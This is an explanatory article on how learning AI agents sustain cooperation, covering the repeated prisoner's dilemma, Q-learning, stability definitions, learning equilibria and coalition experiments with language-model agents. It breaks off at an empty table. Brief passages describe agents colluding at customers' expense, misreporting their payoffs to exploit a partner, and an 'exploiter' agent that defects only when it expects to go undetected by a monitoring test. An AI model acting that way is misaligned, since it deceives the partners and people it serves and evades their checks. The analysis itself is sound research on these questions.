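# Stable cooperation among learning AI agents: what it means, how it is learned, and how it can be audited

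## What is cooperation among learning agents, and why might it not last?

Cooperation among learning agents is behaviour in which several AI programs act for their common benefit, even though each could gain for a while by acting selfishly and each keeps adjusting what it does in response to its own rewards. An agent is any program that observes something, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Game theorists have studied cooperation between self-interested parties since 1950, and computer scientists in the field of reinforcement learning have studied how programs learn from reward. Both fields apply when agents with different owners learn side by side. Such agents can cooperate for a long time and then stop, even if nobody changes their code, because what works for each agent depends on what the others do, and the others are changing too.

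*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperation as a group's ability to act together, voluntarily and successfully, toward a common interest when selfish behaviour looks more attractive to the individual or in the short term. In such a situation, which the paper calls a social dilemma, every agent has an incentive to act selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated.

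The definition covers only the members of the group. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms bidding for a city's contracts. If both bid high, both earn good margins, but if one undercuts the other, it takes the job. The firms cooperate when they both bid high, and the city pays more as a result. Coordination that benefits some agents at the expense of the people a system should serve is called collusion, and game theory describes it with the same mathematics as desirable cooperation.

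### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The game has four payoffs, where T > R > P > S: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating against a defector. The running example uses T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, on the 0-to-1 scale from the simulations in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026). Each cell gives the row agent's payoff, then the column agent's.

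| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.8. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 0.1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two agents that maximize only their own payoffs get 0.1 each, although they would get 0.8 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing only its own.

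It was an open question from the beginning whether real players would end up there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect every time. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, pointed out that playing a hundred rounds with the same partner is a different game from playing a single round.

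### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, an agent can punish a defection in later rounds. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. A reward two rounds away is weighted by δ², and so on. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round follows the current one, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

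The simplest threat is grim trigger: cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect in every later round. Suppose both agents play it. An agent that keeps cooperating collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

while an agent that defects now takes the temptation once and the punishment ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

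δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

This threshold is low. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a δ of 0.22 means the game lasts about 1.3 rounds on average. At δ = 0.8, a value typical of the simulation studies, cooperation is worth 4 and defection 1.4. So when agents fail to cooperate in this game, impatience is unlikely to be the reason.

The argument needs an uncertain ending. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It assumes that each player is sure of the other's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown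 length, except near the end.

Grim trigger supports full cooperation, but threats can also support many other outcomes. The folk theorem describes which ones. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version for two players. If both are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. Their equilibria are "perfect", which means that punishing is also in the punisher's interest. In the running example, an agent can always secure 0.1 by defecting, so every feasible pair of averages above 0.1 qualifies. This includes steady cooperation at 0.8 each, but also an arrangement in which one agent cooperates in every round and its partner in every second round, for averages of 0.4 and 0.9. At δ =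 0.8, the exploited agent would still lose by defecting if that led to permanent mutual defection.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can lopsided arrangements and permanent defection. It does not show which equilibrium a pair of agents will reach. To predict that, we have to specify what strategies the agents can hold and how they change them.

### Four strategies with a memory of one round

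A strategy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action; in machine learning the usual word is policy. Much of the research restricts agents to memory-one strategies, which look back only at the previous round. That round can have gone four ways, and with two possible actions after each there are 16 such strategies and 256 ordered pairs of them. Four strategies matter most:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only it defected | After both defected |
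|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last action. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last action if that earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. Two agents that both play any one of the three conditional strategies cooperate as long as neither defects, so an observer can't tell which strategy they are using. The strategies differ in what happens after one agent defects by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, and each averages 0.5 a round. Two grim-trigger players both defect until they happen to cooperate by mistake in the same round. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect once, earn P, and return to cooperation in the round after.

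Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund drew attention to this advantage in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where the strategy did unexpectedly well in long evolutionary simulations. The strategy corrects occasional mistakes and keeps exploiting a partner that cooperates unconditionally. However, its punishment lasts only one round. A defector gains 0.2 now and loses 0.7 in the next round, so δ must be at least 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for defection to be unprofitable. Against a partner that always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round and averages 0.05, half of what it would get by always defecting.

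### How an agent learns a strategy

Agents can learn these strategies without being programmed with them. A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its strategy in response to experience, and the most common one in this literature is Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a rating Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Each rating estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that situation and chooses well afterwards. With a memory of one round, the table has eight ratings.

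Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest rating. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random instead, so that it also finds out about actions it currently rates low. This is ε-greedy exploration. With two actions, the lower-rated one comes up with probability ε/2. After each round the agent corrects a single entry of its table. In the form that Meylahn and Schäfer use, the correction is

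new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [(1 − δ) · r + δ · (best rating in the next situation)],

where r is the reward just received and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the rating. The factor 1 − δ keeps the ratings on the same scale as the payoffs.

Take α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, and an agent whose last round ended in mutual cooperation. It rates cooperating at 0.70 and defecting at 0.60, so it will normally cooperate. This time it explores and defects, which has a 5% chance of happening. The other agent cooperates, so the defector receives the largest payoff in the game, 1. The next round starts from the situation "only I defected", where partners have tended to retaliate and the agent's highest rating for any action is 0.30. The term in square brackets is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44, and the new rating of defection is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.584.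 The rating falls slightly despite the maximum payoff because it also includes what usually follows defection.

That lesson holds only as long as the partner keeps retaliating. With δ = 0.8 again, the true value of defecting once after mutual cooperation and then acting optimally is 0.28 against grim trigger and about 0.73 against win-stay lose-shift, both below the 0.8 from continued cooperation. Against a partner that has drifted into cooperating unconditionally, it is 1. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, and only the partner's strategy differs. An agent whose table was accurate before its partner drifted will therefore choose the wrong action. When the agent corrects its table and begins to defect, the partner's table becomes outdated too.

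Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) name it as one of two main obstacles for agents that learn independently, along with the existence of multiple equilibria. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when the environment contains other learners. Exploration also makes cooperation harder to sustain, because every random defection tests the partner's willingness to forgive. Switching exploration off would prevent these random defections, but Meylahn and Schäfer argue that deployed agents will probably have to keep exploring to adapt to changing conditions. In their model, agents that never stop exploring keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative strategies.

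When learners reach an equilibrium, it is often a poor one. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of "selfish learners" in a prisoner's dilemma with many rounds. Each learner had a memory-one strategy, which sets the probability of cooperating based on the previous round. It periodically compared this strategy with a slightly altered version and kept the change if it raised its own payoff. From 100,000 random starting points, about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection, although cooperative equilibria were available to all of them.

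Small changes in how agents learn can determine whether they end up cooperating. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), 2,500 agents adjusted their strategies at the same time, each in the direction that most improved its own payoff. The population converged on always defecting when all agents learned at the same speed. With the same game and equilibria, but learning speeds that varied enough from agent to agent, it converged on a generous form of tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best possible.

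### Three timescales

A group of agents can change at different speeds, and "learning to cooperate" can refer to change at any of them. The fastest is reaction within an episode, which is a single game or conversation. A tit-for-tat player reacts when it answers a defection, but its strategy doesn't change. Agents built on sequence models, which include language models, can also learn about their partner within an episode. Over a game of 100 rounds, the agents of Weis and colleagues work out what kind of partner they face and adapt to it, with no change to the model's weights.

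Learning across many interactions is slower. Here the strategy itself changes, through updates to a Q-table or to a network's weights.

The replacement of agents in a population is slower still. In the standard evolutionary model, a strategy's share of the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its score and divided by the average score, so strategies that score above average spread even if no individual learns. Much of what scientists know about the evolution of cooperation comes from such models or from ones in which individuals imitate whoever is doing well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, caution that a mechanism's success under reproduction or imitation does not show that individuals can learn to cooperate from their own experience.

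The main subject here is the middle speed, learning over many interactions in one training run or deployment. "Intermediate timescale" is a working label for it, not an established term. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Suppose a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent settle one order every working day. The buyer's agent can send an honest forecast of demand or inflate it to reserve capacity. The supplier's agent can keep its delivery dates or divert stock to a higher bidder. Within one negotiation, each reacts to the other's offers. Over the following months, both companies update their agents using the record of past orders, and honest forecasts and punctual deliveries may become more or less common. After a year, the manufacturer may replace its agent with another vendor's product,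 and the supplier's agent then faces a new partner.

These two agents would complete about 130 orders in six months, whereas Meylahn and Schäfer ran their simulations for 200 million rounds. Their results can apply to the purchasing agents only if the agents learn far more from each interaction than an agent using a Q-table does, or have already learned most of their strategy in earlier training.

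## Against which changes must cooperation hold to count as stable?

Suppose the manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent have exchanged honest forecasts and on-time deliveries for months. One of them might try a different strategy. Both might agree to overlook a late delivery that should have had consequences. One company might install a new agent that behaves differently, or an agent might leave for another trading partner. Cooperation can survive one of these changes and collapse under another, so game theorists define stability separately for each. Each definition holds every strategy fixed except for the change in question.

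### One agent changes its strategy

Two strategies for the repeated game form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can raise its total discounted payoff, counted from the first round, by switching alone. This condition does not require the strategies to be optimal in situations that never arise when both agents follow them, so an equilibrium can rest on a threat that no agent would want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onward, including histories that the two strategies would never produce. With discounting, it is enough to check that no agent gains, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.

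For a memory-one strategy, that means checking four situations. Take win-stay lose-shift. After mutual cooperation, defecting once earns T + δP over two rounds, against R + δR for cooperating. That gives the threshold already worked out for this strategy:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) ≈ 0.29.

After mutual defection both agents should return to cooperation, and the comparison is the same. In the remaining two situations, where only one agent defected, both should defect. An agent that cooperates instead earns S rather than P and causes another round of mutual defection, so it never gains. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore subgame perfect in the running example whenever δ is at least 0.29. This result depends heavily on the payoffs. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs 1996), a review of the biological literature, uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these the threshold is 2/2 = 1, so no discount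 factor below 1 is high enough.

Tit-for-tat fares worse, although in the running example it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself when δ is at least 0.25. If one agent defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting, and at δ = 0.8 the victim averages T/(1 + δ) ≈ 0.56. If the victim ignored the mistake, both would go back to cooperating and it would average 0.8. It would therefore rather not retaliate, so the threat isn't credible. An agent with δ below 0.25 would do better by retaliating, but it would also gain by exploiting tit-for-tat from the start. At exactly 0.25 the victim is indifferent, but tit-for-tat still fails because, after mutual defection, an agent would gain by cooperating once.

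Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined which of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies would persist if both agents used them. In their model, the agents take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. Three strategies persist over a range of discount factors δ: always defect at any δ, grim trigger when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay lose-shift when δ is above (T − R)/(R − P). Tit-for-tat persists only if T + S = R + P and δ equals (T − R)/(R − S) exactly. It never persists in the running example, where T + S is 1 and R + P is 0.9.

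As Usui and Ueda note, these results match what game theorists knew about subgame perfection. This is probably because a Q-table has a rating for every situation, so an agent with accurate ratings also chooses well in situations that its partner's strategy would normally avoid. However, only one agent learns at a time in this model, which removes the problem of non-stationarity.

### Both agents agree to skip a punishment

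Grim trigger is subgame perfect because neither agent can gain by cooperating alone once both have started to defect. But Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that if the agents can talk, the victim of a defection could propose that both forget it and resume cooperating. In the running example, both would then earn 0.8 a round instead of 0.1. If both agents expect to make that agreement, however, the threat of permanent defection is not credible and does not deter the first defection.

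Debraj Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) give a two-round example. Two players can coordinate on payoffs of 4, 3 or 1 each. The outcomes worth 3 and 1 are equilibria of a single round, but when both aim for 4, either can cheat and get 5. They can still achieve 4 in the first round by agreeing to play for 3 in the second if nobody cheats and for 1 if somebody does. A cheater then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if the players can talk again before the second round, they will pick 3 even after someone has cheated. Cheating then goes unpunished, so they can't achieve 4 in the first round.

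Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and the play that follows one history is never strictly better for both agents than the play that follows another. Grim trigger fails this test. Win-stay lose-shift also fails, but by a smaller margin. At δ = 0.8, its single round of punishment leaves each agent with an average payoff of 0.66, and both would prefer to skip it and get 0.8. Of the three strategies that persist in Usui and Ueda's model, only always defect passes, because it leads to the same play after every history.

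Cooperation can pass the test if the victim gains from the punishment. Suppose that after a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. For the purchasing agents, the punishment might be a steep discount on the order after a late delivery. At δ = 0.8 the victim averages 0.84, which is more than it would get by forgiving, so it has no reason to agree to skip the punishment. The offender averages 0.64. Defecting and then making amends earns T + δS over two rounds, compared with R + δR for cooperating, so the penalty deters defection if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.25. The offender must also be willing to accept the penalty. Refusing earns it P instead of S that round but only postpones the penalty, so it accepts if δ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 0.125.

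In the prisoner's dilemma, agents who can renegotiate don't have to be more patient to sustain cooperation. Farrell and Maskin, crediting Eric van Damme, reported in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible at exactly the same discount factors as subgame-perfect cooperation. But the agents need a longer memory. After a round in which A cooperated and B defected, A has to know whether B was breaking the agreement or punishing A for an earlier defection, and that round looks the same in both cases.

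In other games, renegotiation does limit what agents can sustain, including collusion. Farrell and Maskin found that when two patient firms compete on price and want to share the full collusive profit, their agreement survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of that profit. A firm with a smaller share is too hard to punish without hurting the other firm. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found an incorrect step in the proof of the general conditions for weak renegotiation-proofness and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

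Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, which rules out an equilibrium if both agents would do better in some other weakly renegotiation-proof one. In the running example, permanent defection fails this test once δ is high enough for cooperation. But some games have no equilibrium that passes.

### Newcomers enter a population

The third kind of change is the entry of a few agents with a different strategy into a large population. Agents meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers using any other strategy earn less. Let V(A, B) be what strategy A earns against strategy B. A resists B if V(A, A) > V(B, A), or if these are equal and V(A, B) > V(B, B). Newcomers mostly meet A, so their rare meetings with each other matter only in a tie.

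Different strategies often earn the same payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Among tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates behaves as they do and earns the same, so its strategy can spread by chance. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this case to explain indirect invasion. Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players, but they can once enough of its members cooperate unconditionally. In the running example at δ = 0.8, a defector averages 0.28 against tit-for-tat and 1 against an unconditional cooperator, so it earns more than the cooperators' 0.8 when unconditional cooperators make up more than about 72% of the population.

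Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that the problem applies to every pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomize. Their argument, which Brembs sets out, introduces two newcomers into a population playing tit-for-tat. The first is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The second is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. It does poorly, but mutation keeps a few copies around. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other, so only their meetings with the suspicious newcomer separate them. When tit-for-tat meets it, they take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat averages 0.44 at δ = 0.8. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, so both cooperate from then on, and it averages 0.64. Tit-for-two-tats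 therefore spreads at the expense of tit-for-tat.

Every pure strategy has a twin that, together with a third strategy, can displace it if δ is above a threshold. By the formula in Brembs's review, that threshold is 0.125 in the running example. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed that every equilibrium can be displaced in this way when the game is likely enough to continue. One newcomer spreads by neutral drift and gives a second one an advantage.

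Defection can also be displaced. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates, so it earns as much as they do and can spread by chance. Once it is common, ordinary tit-for-tat can spread too, because it averages 0.44 against suspicious players while defectors get 0.1. As a result, simulated populations alternate between cooperation and defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are.

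Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) qualifies his earlier result. If agents always have some chance of making a mistake, every situation eventually arises, and a strategy's twin no longer behaves identically. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of play. Boyd showed that always defect and a modified tit-for-tat both meet this condition. Win-stay lose-shift also meets it in the running example when δ is above 0.29, because it then does strictly better in each of the earlier comparisons.

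However, mistakes don't guarantee cooperation. Brembs describes a model by Nowak and Sigmund with all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, a small error rate and occasional newcomers. Tit-for-tat gave way to win-stay lose-shift and a more generous strategy, which a parasitic strategy then exploited. Always defect and grim trigger displaced the parasitic strategy, after which tit-for-tat could invade again. With a large error rate, this cycle disappeared and defecting strategies dominated.

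A few newcomers can do even more damage when agents constantly change partners and know each other only by reputation. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied a population in which each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions and a small minority follows fixed strategies regardless of payoff. They proved that, under mild conditions, if defection gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, always defecting is the only equilibrium robust to such a minority. This condition holds in the running example, where the gains are 0.2 and 0.1. Agents then gain the most by defecting against partners with clean records, who are likely to cooperate, so a clean record attracts defection and no agent has a reason to keep one.

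If the gains are the other way round, cooperation can survive provided agents see at least two past actions. Heller and Mohlin also found that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if agents see only what their partner did to opponents who cooperated, so that justified retaliation doesn't count against the partner. The newcomers in all these models bring new strategies, but the same test can be applied to learning rules, and the selfish learning that McAvoy and colleagues simulated often fails it.

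### Agents change groups

When agents can choose whom to work with, cooperation also has to survive departures. The usual model is a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. A partition divides all the agents into groups. It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another existing group or work alone. It is individually stable if every move that would benefit an agent would make some member of the group it joins worse off. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming a new group. Every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, but neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other.

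A related concept, the core, is the set of ways to divide a joint payoff that no subgroup of agents could improve on by leaving. The core may be empty. For example, if any two of three agents can earn 1, and all three together can also earn only 1, then each pair must receive at least 1 to stay, which would take 1.5 in total. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, applies this framework to groups of language-model agents. A classical theorem gives conditions under which the core contains the Shapley value, a division that pays each agent its average contribution over all orders in which the agents could join. The theorem does not apply to Eslami's setting, where each extra agent adds less than the one before, and Eslami claims no stability result.

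Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested six language model agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. For each question in mathematics, factual knowledge or logic, the agents started out divided into groups, and in each round they stated whether they wanted to switch. Only one agent could move at a time. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, which counted as Nash-stable, or after 30 rounds. The agents reached a stable partition in 41.8% of 400 episodes when asked directly for their preference, in 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in 73.2% with a prompt that took them through the members' skills, the gaps between them, the expected performance and the overhead of coordination.

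The paper also derives a lower bound on the probability of stability. Let p be the probability that an agent gives the same answer when asked again about a close decision, and p′ the same for an easy one. If there are K close decisions among N in total, then

Pr(Nash-stable) ≥ p^K · p′^(N − K) · γ,

where γ is the probability that agents with consistent preferences end up in a stable partition. With p = 0.86, p′ = 0.98, K = 5, N = 15 and γ = 0.90, this gives 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

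The observed 73.2% is well above that, but this only weakly supports the theory. Guo and colleagues estimated γ from their own episodes, and using their theoretical minimum of 0.38 instead would lower the bound to about 0.15. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that decisions are independent across agents and comparisons. Guo and colleagues concede that an agent's answers may be correlated, and two agents that run on the same model may well make the same errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) avoids this assumption for a similar protocol by adding the probabilities of error. Its bound on the probability of stability is 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε the error rate of each and η the chance that limited lookahead misses something about their preferences. Adding the errors in the same way for the 15 decisions of Guo and colleagues gives a probability of at least 1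 − 5 × 0.14 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.10 that all are consistent, and multiplying by γ lowers the bound to 0.09.

It is also unclear what the agents' preferences tracked. The paper defines a group's value as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, and splits it equally. With the paper's skill scores, each agent would receive at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair. The only Nash-stable partition under that formula has everyone working alone, yet the groups in the experiment averaged about two members. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents' stated preferences settled, and is little evidence of whether the agents had found the groups that gave them the highest payoffs. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences matter more for stability than good ones. Their data can't separate the two, because the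 quality and consistency of preferences were almost perfectly correlated across the prompting methods.

Some games have no Nash-stable partition. In an example from the same paper, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, but each gets 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one gains by leaving. Working apart is still individually stable and core-stable, because the strong agent would lose by merging.

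### Stable does not mean good

The most stable groups in the experiment were less accurate than the mixed teams. Teams of only Claude agents reached stability in 81.2% of episodes and scored 0.74 for accuracy, against 73.2% and 0.81 for the mixed teams. The definitions for strategies don't measure how good the results are either. Permanent mutual defection meets most of them, although it gives each agent 0.1 when 0.8 is available. If the agents are patient enough, the lopsided arrangement with averages of 0.4 and 0.9 can be both subgame perfect and weakly renegotiation-proof, and so can collusion between two firms at their customers' expense.

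| Definition | Change resisted | Condition | What it ignores | Does mutual defection pass in the running example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | One agent switches strategy | Neither agent gains by switching alone | Whether agents would carry out their threats | Yes |
| Subgame perfection | One agent departs from its strategy after any history | Neither agent gains, whatever has happened before | Changes that both agents make together | Yes |
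| Weak renegotiation-proofness | Both agents skip a punishment | Play after one history is never better for both than play after another | Better equilibria elsewhere | Yes |
| Strong renegotiation-proofness | Both agents move to a better renegotiation-proof equilibrium | No such equilibrium is better for both | Anyone outside the pair | No, if δ is high enough for cooperation |
| Evolutionary stability without mistakes | A few newcomers enter | Every rare newcomer earns less | Large groups of newcomers | No, and neither does any other pure strategy if δ > 0.125 |
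| Evolutionary stability with mistakes | A few newcomers enter | The strategy is the best response to itself after every history | Large groups of newcomers | Yes |
| Nash-stable partition | One agent moves to another group | No agent prefers another group or working alone | Joint departures, and who does which task within a group | Does not apply |
| Core-stable partition | Several agents leave to form a new group | No set of agents would all gain | One agent joining a group that doesn't want it | Does not apply |

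## Can a way of learning itself be an equilibrium?

When two companies each deploy a learning agent, each company directly chooses only its agent's learning rule. The strategy the agent learns also depends on its experience and on the other company's learning rule. Two agents may learn strategies that neither would gain by changing alone, even though one company would have earned more by deploying an agent that learns differently.

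In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché distinguish the base game from the learning game. The base game is the one the agents play, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the learning game, each owner picks a learning rule for their agent before the agents meet, and receives whatever that agent then earns. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, a set of learning rules such that no owner gains by changing only their own agent's rule.

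### A definition with a deadline

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the concept. Game theorists had usually asked where agents end up if they all use the same learning rule. That made sense for people, who are built alike, but programs from different designers don't have to use the same rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore treated the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers.

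Their definition covers a class of games because the agents do not know at the start which game they are in. Two agents, each with k actions, repeatedly play a game with the same unknown payoff table. A pair of learning rules is a learning equilibrium if, for every table in the class, neither agent can raise its long-run average payoff by using a different rule.

An efficient learning equilibrium adds a deadline. Choose any small payoff margin g and any small probability of failure f. There must be a number of rounds N, growing no faster than a polynomial in 1/g, 1/f and k, such that two conditions hold for every payoff table and every t ≥ N:

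- If both agents keep to their rules for t rounds, each averages at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the single round, minus g.
- If one agent departs from its rule in round l, its average by round l + t is at most g higher than if it had kept to the rule, except with probability f.

A deviation can be any other behaviour, from a single changed action to a different algorithm. The deadline matters because a punishment that takes exponentially long to work would hardly deter a designer. "Efficient" refers to this speed, not the size of the payoffs.

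Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such a pair of rules exists whenever each agent can see the other's actions and payoffs, which they call perfect monitoring. Their agents first try every combination of actions, which takes k² rounds. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting payoff table and play it from then on. If one agent deviates, the other tries to hold the deviator's payoff as low as possible, assuming that any untried combination would give the deviator nothing. In each round, either the punishment works as well as expected or the punisher can learn a new entry of the table. Since there are only k² entries, the deviator can't avoid punishment for long.

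In the running example, the agents explore for four rounds and then defect forever, getting 0.1 each, because mutual defection is the table's only Nash equilibrium. To obtain cooperation, Brafman and Tennenholtz define a variant, the Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, in which the agents must come close to the highest possible sum of payoffs and may pay each other to divide it. Under this variant, the agents would cooperate and get 0.8 each, without needing payments. An agent that then defected would collect 1.1 over two rounds instead of 1.6.

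Perfect monitoring is a demanding condition, and Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that the result can fail without it. They constructed two games, A and B, that differ only in the second agent's payoffs. The only equilibrium gives the agents 1 and 500 in A, and 6 and 9 in B. If the first agent can't see the second agent's payoffs, the second can play B as if it were A. The agents then get 1 and 10, so the second gains 1 and the first loses 5 without being able to tell. A supplier's agent could do much the same by acting as if its costs were higher than they are.

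### Why convergence in self-play is not enough

Researchers often test a learning rule in self-play, where both agents use it, and check whether they settle on stable behaviour. This doesn't show that the rule is an equilibrium, because an owner might gain by installing a different one. Suppose both agents learn to maximize the sum of their payoffs. In the running example they settle on cooperation and get 0.8 each. If one owner replaces its agent with a program that always defects, the other agent keeps cooperating, because that gives a total of 1, while mutual defection gives a total of 0.2. The first owner gets 1 instead of 0.8, and the second gets 0.

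Learning rules can also reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game without forming a learning equilibrium. In simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, two selfish learners usually end in mutual defection, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. But an owner facing a selfish learner does better in the long run with a learning rule that also considers the partner's payoff, so two selfish rules are not a learning equilibrium.

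### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat, a family of learning rules meant to cooperate with itself and to make switching to another rule unprofitable. It works in four steps.

The owners first agree on a welfare function, which scores how good a pair of payoffs is for both sides together. The experiments use the sum of the two rewards.

They also agree on how the agents will optimize it. Each agent trains a neural-network version of Q-learning on the summed rewards and explores by choosing actions at random, favoring those it rates higher. A temperature parameter sets how random these choices are. The temperature falls over time on a known schedule, but each agent has to estimate the other's starting temperature.

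The agent sees only its counterpart's actions, so it has to infer from them whether the counterpart is still following this procedure. It compares two models of those actions. One is a simulated cooperative learner, with the starting temperature that best fits the actions. The other is a neural network fitted to the actions without assuming any goal. After each episode of 20 steps, the agent repeatedly resamples the recent actions and checks which model predicts each sample better. Roughly, it concludes that the counterpart has defected if the cooperative model does worse in more than a fraction q of the samples, so a lower q makes the test more sensitive.

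If the test detects a defection, the agent plays one episode using a strategy it has trained to minimize the counterpart's reward. It announces the punishment so that the counterpart does not mistake it for a new defection, and it returns to cooperation after the episode.

Clifton and Riché tried this in two social dilemmas. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and slight random noise. The second was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so the two do best if each collects only its own. In results averaged over ten runs, agents with q = 0.95 learned to cooperate with each other in both games. They also ended up cooperating with an "exploiter" that simulated the test and defected only when it expected to go undetected. Learning tit-for-tat kept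 punishing a learner that maximized only its own reward, which left both with low payoffs.

The early phase went less smoothly. These are the average payoffs per step over the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation would give each agent −1. The first number is the payoff of the agent named on the left.

| | Partner uses learning tit-for-tat, q = 0.95 | Partner is an exploiter, q = 0.95 |
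|---|---|---|
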